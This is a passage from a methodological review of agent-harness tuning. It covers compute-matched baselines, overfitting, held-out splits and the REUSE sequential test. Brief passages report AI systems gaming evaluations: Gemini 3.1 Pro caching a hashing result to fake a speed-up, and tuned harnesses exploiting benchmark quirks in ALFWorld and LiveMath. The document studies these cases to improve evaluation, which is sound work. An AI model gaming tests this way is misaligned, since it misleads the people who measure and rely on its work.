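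With GPT-4o-mini, a tree search found at least one correct plan on 153 of 183 tasks, compared with 139 for plain sampling. Plain sampling served as a *compute-matched baseline*, a common safeguard in which a simpler system receives as much computation as the more elaborate one. Both methods made 32 requests per task and used about 240,000 tokens. But the tree search also used a different prompt. When plain sampling was given that prompt as a *prompt-matched control*, it found correct plans on 154 tasks.

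In practice, the "tree search" had become plain sampling. The search program offers five kinds of reasoning step, but this configuration used only one. For each request, the model wrote a complete plan independently of its earlier ones.

One task shows what the prompt changed. The system had to create a high-resolution image, then identify objects and landslides in that image in two separate steps. With the plain sampler's original prompt, 25 of 32 attempts wrongly passed the output of the object step to the landslide step. With the tree's prompt, the plain sampler made this mistake once and produced 29 correct plans.

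The clean-up program that standardizes plans before grading also contributed. Before clean-up, the tree search had correct plans on 145 tasks, the control on 148 and plain sampling on 139. Clean-up raised the tree search to 153 and the control to 154 but left plain sampling at 139. Eight tasks of the tree search's 14-task lead over plain sampling therefore appeared only after clean-up, which seems unrelated to search.

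With a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, tree search had little advantage over plain sampling. In two runs, tree search found correct plans on 162 and 157 tasks, and plain sampling on 159 and 162, while the control found them on 160. The audit does not show that tree search is useless in general. A pilot on 40 tasks tested a search that did use feedback from earlier attempts. That search and plain sampling each found 35 correct plans, but the pilot was too small to rule out a real difference.

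Whether the tree search helped at all depended on the selector. These are the numbers of correct final plans with GPT-4o-mini:

| | Majority vote | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 121 | 123 |
| Tree search | 131 | 112 |

The tree search leads plain sampling by 10 tasks with voting, a difference that could be chance, and trails it by 11 with the judge. The judge saw at most eight different plans per task and no vote counts. The tree search produced more than eight valid plans on 27 tasks, while plain sampling did so on 7. The tree search's greater variety probably made a correct plan more likely to appear but harder for this judge to pick out.

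### Where the correct plans were lost

The audit splits each result into three stages to locate the failures. *Discovery* succeeds if any candidate is correct, which is the same as oracle selection. *Validation* succeeds if a correct candidate passes an automatic check of its structure, for example that each step uses only tools that exist and outputs from earlier steps. *Selection* succeeds if the vote returns a correct plan.

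The researchers applied this split to eleven sets of candidates from the two models. Validation never removed the last correct plan for a task. Selection lost a correct plan on 18 to 34 tasks in each set, whereas the final scores of different sampling methods differed by at most 11 tasks within a model and run. In 265 of the 289 losses, a wrong plan had more votes, and the other 24 were ties. Strict grading accounted for only three of the 60 losses that the researchers examined, in which the winning plan was a harmless reordering of the correct steps. The other 57 winning plans had real errors.

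A better verifier might recover these plans. The researchers gave GPT-4o the three plans with the most votes and the specifications of the relevant tools, but not the vote counts. They first tested GPT-4o on 181 cases in which the vote had failed but one of the three plans was correct. It chose the correct plan in 90 cases, compared with 66 expected from random guessing. A developer who tested the verifier only on past failures would conclude that it helps.

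In deployment, there is no way to tell which votes have failed. Applying the verifier to all 1,105 cases with more than one valid plan fixed the same 90 errors but overturned 175 correct choices, so the total number of correct selections fell from 1,141 to 1,056. The cases are not independent, because they come from nine sets of candidates for the same 183 tasks, but the number of correct selections fell in eight of the nine sets.

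This result does not hold for every verifier. The selector that Sunkaraneni and colleagues used on software bugs recovered 78% of the difference between a single attempt and oracle selection. In another test, they held a different model's candidate solutions fixed and found that giving the selector more information about the code raised the share of the possible gain it recovered from 24% to 40%.

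Chen and colleagues then let their verifier overrule only close votes, to limit the damage. The best of eight cut-offs for a close vote gained four cases, but the researchers had chosen it using the evaluation results. When they chose the cut-off on some runs and tested it on another, the verifier corrected 38 errors and overturned 39 correct choices.

Some evaluation tasks also influenced the audit's own setup. For GPT-4o-mini, two helped set the number of samples, and five, including those two, helped set the width of another search method. For the Qwen model, five evaluation tasks helped set the number of samples. This calibration matched the number of model requests, not accuracy, so it could do little to favour one method. Without the five tasks used for GPT-4o-mini, the prompt-matched control found correct plans on 150 of 178 tasks, the tree search on 148 and plain sampling on 135.

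## How much of a harness's gain survives controlled tests

The DisasterBench audit traced an apparent search gain to a better prompt. In 2026, several other groups tested whole tuned harnesses with similar controls. They checked whether a simpler method using the same amount of computation would have raised the score as much, and whether the gain appeared on tasks not used in tuning. Average gains on those tasks range from zero to about 13 points.

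### Harness tuning against plain repetition

Besides objecting that Meta-Harness and Agentic Harness Engineering tune and report on the same tasks, Wang and colleagues pointed out that neither study compared its tuned harness with the starting harness given just as many attempts. They made that comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each method could make five attempts at every task:

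- *Parallel sampling* makes five independent attempts with the starting harness and returns one.
- *Sequential refinement* keeps the same harness but gives each attempt a summary of the previous one.
- *Harness evolution* runs the Agentic Harness Engineering loop for five rounds, with one attempt at each task per round.
- *Harness scaling* builds a separate harness for each task and revises it after every attempt.

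These are the average scores over the three models, with two runs of each:

| Method | Without official tests | With official tests | With official tests, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

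Without the tests, the model had to judge its own attempts. Harness evolution then scored slightly below the starting harness, while parallel sampling gained about 4 points.

With the tests, harness evolution trails parallel sampling by 12 points, but the two are scored differently. Parallel sampling counts a task as solved if any of its five attempts passes (oracle selection), whereas harness evolution's 69.7% is a single-attempt score. When harness evolution is also credited for any of its five attempts, it reaches 79.0% and trails by only 3 points.

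Even so, the result weakens the defence that Terminal-Bench is a discovery problem, because repeating the 89 tasks with the original harness worked at least as well for solving them as searching for a new one. In other command-line work, nobody will have the official tests needed to reach 82.0%. The realistic alternative there is parallel sampling in which the model picks its own best attempt. It scored 72.3%, a little above the tuned harness, but it needs five attempts per task instead of one.

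Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the harness will be used. Wang and colleagues compared five rounds of search on 89 tasks with sampling each task five times, since both take 445 attempts. On 10,000 further tasks, the tuned harness would need 10,000 more attempts, while fivefold sampling would need 50,000. A compute-matched baseline for a reusable harness should therefore match the compute used to run it and count the search compute separately.

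The results were similar with a larger budget. With ten attempts per task and Opus 4.6, harness evolution scored 73.6% on single attempts and solved 86.5% of tasks at least once, compared with 88.7% for parallel sampling. Harness scaling solved 94.4% at least once and sequential refinement 93.1%, a difference of about one task.

The edits help explain why. On the damaged-database task, the loop that revises a harness for each task added an instruction for the next attempt to verify "all 11 records", a count specific to that database. Wang and colleagues found that most such edits stored fixes a capable agent could rediscover in a single attempt, while a consistent set of hard tasks stayed unsolved.

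### What 34 held-out tasks can show

Wang and colleagues also split the benchmark into 45 tasks for tuning, 10 for choosing a harness and 34 for testing it. The starting harness and the tuned one both averaged 63.2% on the test tasks. By model, the change was +1.2 points for Opus 4.6, zero for GPT-5.4 and −1.4 for GPT-5.4 mini. Wang and colleagues read this as a sign of severe overfitting.

The results support only a weaker claim, because a real gain of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. A score of 63.2% on 34 tasks has a standard error of 8.3 points. If the two harnesses' results have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between them has the same standard error, so one comparison has a 95% margin of 16 points either way. Averaging all six comparisons, from two runs of three models, would reduce the margin to 6.6 points either way if they were independent, but they cannot be, because they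 share the same tasks.

The gain was also small to begin with. When Wang and colleagues tuned and tested on the same 89 tasks, harness evolution raised the single-attempt score by only 2.1 points, from 67.6% to 69.7%, so a fall to zero is weak evidence of overfitting. The ten-round run with Opus 4.6 comes closer to the expected pattern, with a gain of 5.1 points on shared tasks and a loss of 0.3 on held-out ones, but that difference is within chance error too. The experiment does show that this loop, on this budget, produced no large improvement in a harness for frontier models. The original loop had a larger budget of ten rounds with two attempts per task.

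### Games in which tuning helped

The same researchers found large gains in ARC-AGI-3, where an agent revises its harness while it plays. With Claude Opus 4.8, the improvement was 34 points, far more than chance would explain, since the differences across the 25 games give a standard error of about 7 points. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the average rose from 21.1 to 38.2. In both cases the fixed harness was already well engineered.

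Most of the improvement came from programs the agents wrote. When an agent could revise only its notes, the averages were 59.3 for Opus 4.8 and 25.9 for GPT-5.6 Terra. In one game that depends on comparing symbols, GPT-5.6 Terra with notes alone was still on the second of six levels after 1,415 actions. When it could also write programs, it wrote one that matched the symbols pixel by pixel and finished all six levels in 256 actions.

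The budget in these games was 2,000 game actions, not a fixed amount of computation. Reasoning and inspecting the screen did not count toward the budget, and GPT-5.6 Terra ran its own tools almost 200 times per game. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra thinking.

On five longer games from the EdgeBench benchmark, each with a 12-hour limit, harness revision raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. With so few games, neither increase is clearly above zero. None of these game results show whether the gains transfer to other games, because each harness was tested only on the game used to revise it.

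### Splitting a gain into shortcuts, compute and a remainder

A held-out test shows whether a gain carries over but not where it came from. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, proposed a way to divide it. They score four systems on the search set: the starting harness, the tuned harness, the starting harness with as much computation as the tuned one uses, and the tuned harness with its shortcuts disabled. Three differences follow:

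compute = scaled starting harness − starting harness

overfitting = tuned harness − tuned harness without shortcuts

remainder = tuned harness without shortcuts − scaled starting harness

Extra compute, overfitting and a remainder add up to the whole gain. Suppose tuning raises a score from 40% to 60%, extra compute alone raises the starting harness to 45%, and the tuned harness scores 50% without its shortcuts. Then compute accounts for 5 of the 20 points, overfitting for 10 and the remainder for 5.

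Ding and colleagues applied this to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and tuning method. The methods were Meta-Harness, Agentic Harness Engineering and SkillOpt, which edits only a document of written advice. In 21 combinations the gain was statistically significant. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of it and compute for 14%, which leaves 32%. But the averages hide large differences between the four benchmarks:

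| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Compute | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (finding many varied answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The overall figure of 54% depends on how many combinations came from each benchmark. Weighting the four benchmarks equally would give 44% for overfitting and 22% for compute. The 54% therefore describes only this collection of experiments and does not estimate how much a typical harness overfits.

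The most extreme case is ALFWorld, where Meta-Harness was tuning a harness for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. The proposer, Claude Opus 4.8, expanded the program from 66 lines to 503, adding a table of likely locations for 47 kinds of object and fixed recipes for each chore, such as taking anything that needs heating to the microwave. The finished agent was an ordinary program that reached 100% on the search games without ever calling Qwen3.5-0.8B.

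This program also solved 93.3% of the held-out games, although more than half of them involved kinds of chores that were not in the search games. Ding and colleagues suggest that the proposer had already learned the benchmark during training. A conventional held-out test would have shown an excellent result.

All three tuning methods found the same flaw in LiveMath. One answer option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. This option appears in 21 of the 35 search questions and 53 of the 124 test questions, and it is the right answer every time. The harness that Meta-Harness tuned for the 0.8B model got all 53 of those test questions right but only 22 of the other 71.

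CREATE rewards large, varied sets of answers, so more model calls raise the score directly. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the tuned harness made 20 calls per question. Giving the starting harness the same number of calls reproduced 49% of the gain.

The estimated share of a harness's gain that comes from extra compute is accurate only if the baseline gets the same amount of compute as the harness. The harness from Agentic Harness Engineering averaged 2.46 calls per question on CREATE, but its baseline received three, so the estimate of 75% is probably slightly too high. In one SWE-bench comparison, the baseline moved from the best of two attempts to the best of three, with the best attempt chosen using the official tests. This overstates how much a third attempt would help a user without those tests.

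### Who decides what counts as a shortcut

A language model inspects the tuned harness for shortcuts and proposes the smallest change that would disable each one, and a person then reviews the proposal. Ding and colleagues define overfitting as exploiting a pattern specific to the benchmark instead of getting better at the intended task. Constant answers and lookup tables of solutions clearly qualify, but many other mechanisms are borderline.

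ALFWorld again shows how hard it is to decide what counts as overfitting. The reviewers counted advice to look for food on countertops and dining tables as overfitting, though the same advice is common sense in a real kitchen. A program that wins 93% of games without any model calls is very useful to someone who wants to play ALFWorld, but nearly useless to someone who wants a household robot. Whether something counts as overfitting depends on which tasks the score is supposed to represent, and another reviewer could reasonably disagree with these labels.

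Ding and colleagues call their overfitting figure a lower bound because the inspection may miss shortcuts. But the figure can be too high if some of what they disable is useful knowledge rather than a shortcut.

The inspection also cannot detect general rules that were selected by luck, so the method counts any gain from that luck as part of the remainder. In two SWE-bench combinations, the method assigned the whole gain to the remainder, yet the tuned harness did worse than the starting one on held-out tasks. Those gains were four and six tasks out of 48, about as large as the winner's curse could produce.

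Some of the shares are based on equally little data. For Qwen3-4B on SWE-bench, the reported split was 23% overfitting, 23% compute and 54% remainder, but the total gain was 13 tasks, so the shares are 3, 3 and 7 tasks. The overfitting share comes from a rule that warns the agent when its patch adds 12 or more lines, based on the short successful patches in the search set.

Capping the percentages hides further information. Ding and colleagues limit the overfitting share to between 0% and 100%, limit the compute share to whatever is left, and assign the rest to the remainder. Suppose tuning adds 10 points, disabling the shortcuts removes 12, and extra computation alone would have added 3. The remainder is then −5 points, and the uncapped shares are 120%, 30% and −50%. Capping changes them to 100%, 0% and 0%. Readers can no longer see that computation would have helped, or that the tuned harness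 without its shortcuts is worse than the scaled starting harness. The averages also give a gain of 8 points the same weight as a gain of 100.

The researchers then tested the usual remedy by giving Meta-Harness each candidate's validation score, but not the validation tasks, and choosing the harness with the highest validation score. Compared with choosing by search score, this raised the held-out score by an average of 8.0 points on ALFWorld, 8.5 on SWE-bench and 0.8 on LiveMath, and lowered it slightly on CREATE. It helped in 10 of 16 combinations and hurt in 6.

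Ding and colleagues conclude that validation did not reliably prevent overfitting, and note that the held-out gain was smaller than the search gain in 14 of the 16 combinations. That comparison is harsh, because the winner's curse inflates the search gain. An average improvement of 8 points on two benchmarks is substantial. Validation failed more clearly on LiveMath, where the validation questions contain the same flawed answer option as the search questions, so choosing by validation score cannot reject a shortcut that exploits it.

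### Shortcuts that held-out tasks share

*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a *benchmark-wide shortcut*. It relies on something all the tasks have in common, so it raises both the search score and the held-out score. A task-specific shortcut, such as recognizing one question and opening a particular file, fails on any new question.

The main example is OfficeQA, a set of questions about old US Treasury bulletins. A statement of units, such as "in thousands of dollars", comes directly before a table 95% of the time. A harness with an instruction to check the line above each table will do well on questions from this collection, but it may do badly on documents that put the units in a footnote. An instruction to record the unit of every number would help with both, because the task itself requires it.

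To tell the two apart, Zhu and colleagues change the presentation of the tasks while keeping the questions, answers and evidence. They might move documents between folders or return search results in another format. Such a change can make the tasks harder for any harness, so they compare gains instead of scores:

lost gain = gain on the original version − gain on the altered version.

If tuning raises a score from 60% to 70% on the original test but only from 55% to 57% on the altered version, 8 of the 10 points gained depended on the presentation.

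Their method, CHASE, builds this check into tuning. After each round, a second model called the Challenger looks for the change in presentation that most reduces the new harness's gain. CHASE then checks automatically that the change leaves the tasks intact and confirms the loss on fresh tasks. The altered version joins an archive, and every later harness must keep its gain on all archived versions, within a small tolerance. In the first round on OfficeQA, the tuned harness led the starting one by 8.2 points. When the Challenger changed the format of the search results, the tuned harness fell 5.1 points behind. This comparison used only 49 questions, so the original lead was four questions.

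The clearest results come from Syn-Ledger, a set of artificial accounting tasks in which the researchers planted the shortcuts and could therefore remove them all. They used 208 tasks for the final test:

| Harness | With shortcuts | Shortcuts removed | Gain with shortcuts | Gain without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 81.9% | 15.2% | – | – |
| HarnessEvolve, a rival tuning method | 93.6% | 18.3% | 11.7 | 3.0 |
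| CHASE | 87.2% | 38.3% | 5.3 | 23.1 |

HarnessEvolve lost 8.7 points of its gain, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 14.9. CHASE had the lower score on the original tasks but by far the higher score without the planted shortcuts. The starting harness's score fell by 67 points, so the model was already relying on the shortcuts before any tuning. A large drop on altered tasks therefore doesn't prove that tuning was harmful unless the starting harness is also tested on them.

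The evidence from real benchmarks is more limited. Zhu and colleagues changed the formatting of bug reports and the order of fields in tool outputs for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. HarnessEvolve's gain fell from 8.6 to 3.8 points, and CHASE's fell from 11.4 to 10.5. But the test had only 21 tasks with five attempts each, so the 4.8 points HarnessEvolve lost equal 5 of the 105 attempts.

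On 76 held-out questions from OfficeQA, CHASE improved on the starting harness by only 0.9 points and HarnessEvolve by 1.3. With the altered format, HarnessEvolve's lead grew to 2.6 points because the starting harness's score fell more.

Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound on how much of the gain could still depend on shortcuts. With 76 questions, two versions of the benchmark and 95% confidence, the bound includes 68 points for sampling error alone. It also assumes that some combination of the archived changes would remove every shortcut, which nobody can verify on a real benchmark. An altered version can show that a gain depends on one feature of the presentation, but passing the test is little evidence about features the Challenger did not change.

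### Gains that did carry over

Several studies report clear gains on tasks that played no part in tuning. The strongest evidence comes from *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which kept whole groups of tasks apart. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, it tuned on one software project, used two others to choose the harness and tested it on three more. Facts about the first project's code would therefore have been useless in the test.

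*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a loop modelled on Agentic Harness Engineering to tune harnesses for two small Qwen models on DeepPlanning, a travel-planning benchmark. It made every decision using 48 tasks, then tested on 72 others. *MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a harness that looks up similar past tasks and adjusts itself to each new one without labels.

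The next table compares their results with those of Wang and colleagues. The last column estimates the sampling error of each gain from the number of tasks, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two harnesses. The estimate does not account for the reduction in error from repeated runs, and it is an upper limit for DeepPlanning because that benchmark gives partial credit.

| Study and benchmark | Held-out tasks | Gain (points) | Standard error (points) |
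|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, GAIA2 (smartphone assistant) | 300 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| Park and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro | 237 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| Park and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Tian and colleagues, DeepPlanning, 4B model | 72 | 13.3 | 5.4 |
| Tian and colleagues, DeepPlanning, 9B model | 72 | 11.9 | 5.9 |
| Huang and colleagues, Terminal-Bench | 18 | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 34 | 0.0 | 8.3 |

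The two largest tests show gains about three times their standard errors, which chance cannot easily explain. The three Terminal-Bench results are compatible with one another, although they look contradictory, because a true gain of 5 points could plausibly produce all three.

A second AutoSaddler tuning run on GAIA2 produced a gain of 5.6 points instead of 9.0, so a single run gives only a rough estimate of how much the method helps. Park and colleagues also did not match computation in their main comparison. Their tuner could raise the agent's step limit, so part of the gain may have come from extra steps.

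The MemoHarness result amounts to one and a half tasks out of 18, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they give no confidence intervals. Their harness used 1.7 times as many input tokens as the harness it beat, although most were cheap cached tokens. When they moved the harness to six other models on the same benchmark, every model improved, by an average of 10 points. That consistency is encouraging, but one favourable draw of tasks would help all six. On six other benchmarks, the gains were small or absent. The largest was on SWE-Bench Pro, where the score rose from 0.706 to 0.765, which would match one extra success in 17 tasks.

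A harness's gain can shrink on tasks and models it wasn't tuned for. In a small experiment reported in *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tuned a harness for the model LongCat-2.0 on three tasks that involve making software run faster, each scored from 0 to 1. The gain was 0.12 on those three tasks, 0.06 on other tasks of the same family and 0.03 with a different model, GPT-5.5. There was no clear gain on unrelated families. The new rules were general: find out what the scorer rewards, try a larger change when progress stalls, and protect the best version so far.

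Li and colleagues also found that a transferred gain can be false. In a separate experiment, models wrote down lessons from one task and used them on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lesson from its first task was to imitate a computation instead of performing it. When asked to speed up a standard hashing function, it stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed run. Its best score rose by 0.62, though the function was no faster.

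*EMHO* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tuned harnesses for simulated robots that navigate rooms and handle objects, using half of each benchmark for the search and holding out the other half. Across two models and two kinds of task, the gains averaged 13.6 points on the search half and 10.2 on the held-out half. The held-out gain was larger in one of the four model-task combinations.

These held-out gains are also too high, because each uses the best held-out score among the harnesses from ten rounds. Judging by the percentages, navigation probably had about 60 graded episodes per category. If ten equally good harnesses were each tested on 60 episodes, and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best score would be about 7 points too high. The reported held-out gains for navigation were 8.0 and 9.3 points.

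### What separates the successes from the failures

Tuning seems to help most when the agent fails for reasons a harness can fix. Tian and colleagues sorted failed attempts by their first visible symptom. Some agents repeated the same call, ran out of steps or ran into the harness's own restrictions, while others delivered a complete but poor plan. With the 4B model, tuning raised the share of held-out attempts that delivered any plan from 55% to 90%. On the development tasks, failures from repeating calls or running out of steps fell from 64% of attempts to 37%, but poor plans rose from 10% to 28%, as many attempts that had previously got stuck now finished with a poor plan.

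Wang and colleagues may have found little gain on Terminal-Bench because a frontier model with a shell and a short prompt already solves most of the tasks it is capable of solving, and a new harness cannot supply the reasoning that the rest require. Across nine tuning runs with eight models, Tian and colleagues found gains of 5 to 14 points in five runs and none in three. The failures under the starting harness indicated which runs would benefit.

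The kind of edit also matters. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, most of the gain came from new tools, a record of the agent's progress and a file of lessons, while rules that blocked or forced certain actions made little difference. Park and colleagues found that changes to code and changes to wording fixed failing tasks at similar rates (55% and 58%), but changes to code broke fewer previously working tasks (8% against 17%). The gains in ARC-AGI-3 also came largely from new tools. But the ALFWorld controller was pure code and still encoded the benchmark, so writing changes as code does not prevent this.

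In AutoSaddler, the tuner's method of choosing among edits made the largest difference. Removing its validation tasks and its review of what each edit broke lowered the GAIA2 score from 62.0% to 50.6%, below the starting harness's 53.0%. In the same study, Meta-Harness, which had no separate validation set, gained 0.2 points on GAIA2 and lost 2.0 on SWE-Bench Pro.

Validation worked in AutoSaddler partly because the validation tasks came from different projects or simulated users than the tuning tasks. An edit that suited only one project would fail validation. The LiveMath validation questions shared the flawed option with the tuning questions, so they did not protect against edits that relied on it.

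## Ways to keep held-out data from shaping the final system

AutoSaddler separates tuning tasks from validation tasks. A developer can extend this separation to the whole system by using different tasks to write the prompts, calibrate the verifier, fit the selector and run the final test. If there are too few tasks for that, the developer can evaluate on the held-out tasks repeatedly during tuning but limit the information the tuning loop receives from them.

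### Separate tasks for each component

Sharing the tuning tasks between components cannot bias a score that comes from an untouched test set, but it can produce a worse system.

Suppose a prompt gets 80% of answers right on the tasks the developer used to write it and 65% on fresh tasks. The developer uses the same tuning tasks to set the verifier's pass mark and wants 90% of accepted answers to be right. If the verifier accepts every right answer, it can also accept 44% of the wrong ones and still meet that target. At the same acceptance rates, only 81% of accepted answers are right on fresh tasks, because the prompt gets more answers wrong there. The developer would have set a stricter pass mark using tasks that had not shaped the prompt. Likewise, a selector fitted on the tasks used to repair the verifier will give too much weight to the verifier's scores.

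Similar tasks should stay on the same side of a split. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026), a technical report on efficient agent harnesses, used 20 families of web-page tasks from the MiniWoB++ benchmark, with eight tasks in each. Four families supplied the 32 training tasks, another four the 32 validation tasks, and the other twelve the 96 test tasks. The report also left out numbered and pop-up variants, which could have put near copies of one task on both sides. Splitting by family makes the test more demanding but its results less precise. If results within a family have a correlation of 0.3, the 96 test tasks carry about as much information as 31 independent ones.

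The tuner can still use its training tasks without restriction. *ActiveSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lets a tuner choose after each round which failures to revisit and which new tasks to try. Because it chooses only among training tasks, these choices do not affect the separate test set.

No split protects against a quirk that all the tasks share, such as the flawed answer option that Ding and colleagues found in LiveMath.

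### What a four-way split costs

The developer with 200 tasks could give 50 to each of the four jobs. The next table shows how precisely test sets of different sizes would measure a true accuracy of 60%.

| Tasks kept for the final test | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 | 13.6 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 9.6 |
| 140 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 6.8 |

With 50 test tasks, the tuned system would have to beat the starting one by about 14 points for the interval to exclude zero, assuming their results have a correlation of 0.5. The other three jobs also become harder, because 50 tasks are few for writing a prompt or finding a verifier's typical mistakes.

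It is often better to tune the selector on the same tasks as the prompt than to set aside separate tasks for it, because the selector then gets more tasks. Suppose one selector is 4 points more accurate than another, and on 10% of tasks one is right and the other wrong. The developer would pick the better selector about 82% of the time with 50 tasks and about 94% of the time with 150. Any luck in the prompt's results affects both selectors in much the same way, so it distorts the comparison little. Sharing tasks is less suitable for setting the verifier's pass mark, which depends on how often the prompt is wrong, because the prompt's own tuning tasks understate that rate. With 200 tasks, a reasonable compromise is to use 100 for all the tuning and 100 for the final test, and to calibrate the verifier by cross-fitting within the first 100.

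A separate final test does not always give a more accurate score. Suppose a developer picks the highest-scoring of ten equally good configurations whose errors have a correlation of 0.75. Using all 200 tasks both to choose and to report gives a score 2.7 points too high on average, with a root-mean-square error of 4.1 points. Choosing on 100 tasks and reporting on the other 100 removes the bias but raises the root-mean-square error to 4.9 points.

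The leaked score is slightly closer to the truth here, but its bias always favours the tuned system. Averaging many such studies would cancel most of the noise in clean scores, but the 2.7-point bias in leaked scores would remain and look like a gain from tuning. Leaked scores also lose their small advantage when the list of configurations is longer. With 240 configurations, their typical error is 5.8 points.

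### Freezing the system and sealing the test

Separate test tasks help only if nothing in the system changes after the developer sees their results. *HarnessMinusMinus* froze the code, the model, the prompt, the rules for admitting actions, the action budget and the scorer before the test, then ran all 96 test tasks and reported every outcome. If the scorer isn't frozen, a developer who sees a disappointing result can find reasons to grade some answers more generously.

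A frozen system may still record information during a test. *WorldFact-Bench* (2026), which tests whether images are consistent with facts about the world, includes an agent that records what it has verified about an image. The researchers tuned the agent's instructions on validation images, then froze those instructions before the test. During the test, the agent updates its record of the current image but cannot use test labels or revise its instructions.

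*Pistis Technical Report* (2026) froze a search agent's tuned harness, including its code, prompts and configuration, and ran it once on a test set that had played no part in choosing a version. It scored 28.6%, compared with 26.8% for the original harness. Leakage cannot explain that 1.8-point gain, but chance might. If the two harnesses' results correlate at 0.5, distinguishing a difference of that size from zero would take about 2,400 tasks.

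A developer who uses the sealed test set to choose a system can easily gain more than that. *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization* (2026) reports test scores for ten harnesses from a Meta-Harness search. On mathematics problems, the harness with the best development score reached 46.0% with a Gemini model and 29.0% with a Sonnet model. Choosing the harness with the best test score instead raised these figures to 49.0% and 32.5%. Some of the increase may be real, since the development scores ranked the harnesses imperfectly, but it is impossible to tell how much from scores on the same test tasks.

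If developers hold the test labels, only self-discipline stops them from consulting the labels again. It is safer for another person, or a program the developers cannot change, to hold the labels, run the frozen system and return the score. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) suggests that scientific journals could do this by keeping part of a widely used dataset in a vault. Whoever holds the labels should also log the date of every query, the exact version of the system and the information returned. The log should include crashed runs and informal trials, because developers can learn from those too.

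Once a developer has acted on a test result, they can move the test tasks into the tuning set and replace them with new ones. The new tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones, as the rebuilt ImageNet test set showed, so the developer must run both the old and new systems on them to compare the two.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires fresh reference data after each change the loop adopts. Its rule accepts a change only if it brings a large enough gain on tasks the current system fails and alters results on the others by no more than a set amount. Suppose the system fails 40% of tasks, and a change adds 8 points to the overall score by fixing some of those failures. Performance on the other 60% shifts by at most 5 points on average. Even if every shift is a loss, this lowers the overall score by at most 3 points, so the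 net gain is at least 5 points before allowing for sampling error.

The drawback is the amount of new data needed. If each decision needs 200 tasks, five adopted changes would use up 1,000. ZayxShawn (2026) argues in *PACE* that an automatic loop rarely has that many fresh labelled tasks.

### Limiting what each query reveals

When fresh tasks are scarce, the loop has to reuse old ones, so the amount of information in each evaluation result matters a lot. *VERSE* measures final performance on separate test tasks but gives its optimizer a short summary of the validation results after each round. The summary contains the accuracy so far, which validation tasks the latest edit fixed or broke, whether those changes recurred on a rerun, and how often the harness code raised errors.

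Showing a proposer which tasks an edit fixed or broke can reveal far more about the validation set than showing it the accuracy. With 100 validation tasks and one round of feedback, the description-length bound on the gap between validation accuracy and accuracy on new tasks is 15 points if the feedback is a single yes or no, 20 if it is an exact score, and 75 if it shows which tasks the edit fixed, broke or left unchanged. This feedback doesn't inflate the headline score in *VERSE*, which comes from other tasks, but it makes validation accuracy a less reliable guide to which harness to keep.

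### REUSE

Sun and colleagues designed REUSE, short for Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution, to test a long series of changes on one fixed set of tasks. It adds no noise to its answers, unlike Thresholdout, and returns no scores, unlike the Ladder. Each round works as follows:

1. The proposer suggests K candidates, using separate development data and the decisions from earlier rounds.
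2. REUSE runs each candidate and the current system on the same n held-out tasks.
3. For each candidate, it counts the tasks that only the candidate solves, n₊, and the tasks that only the current system solves, n₋. It ignores tasks on which the two systems have the same result.
4. It calculates how likely a fair coin would be to give at least n₊ heads in n₊ + n₋ tosses. This is a *paired sign test*.
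5. If that probability is below a strict limit for at least one candidate, REUSE promotes the passing candidate with the largest measured gain. Otherwise it keeps the current system.
6. The proposer learns only which candidate won promotion, if any.

The coin represents a candidate that is no better than the current system, which would win at most half of the disagreements on average.

The limit becomes stricter as the search goes on. Let α be the acceptable chance of making any false promotion in the whole run, and let p be the number of promotions before round t. Each comparison receives an error allowance of

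δ = α × w_t × v_p / [ C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1) ],

where w_t = 1/[t(t + 1)], v_p = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)], and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds ended in promotions. The experiments use half of δ for the sign test and the other half to estimate a guaranteed minimum gain.

### Why the guarantee holds

REUSE avoids the usual problem of adaptive testing because the held-out tasks can influence the proposer only through the list of past decisions. Suppose we fix the proposer's random choices, its development data and the starting system before drawing the held-out tasks. For every possible list of decisions, we could then work out which system would be in place and which candidates the proposer would suggest next. This gives a tree of comparisons that doesn't depend on the held-out tasks, so the ordinary sign test is valid for each comparison.

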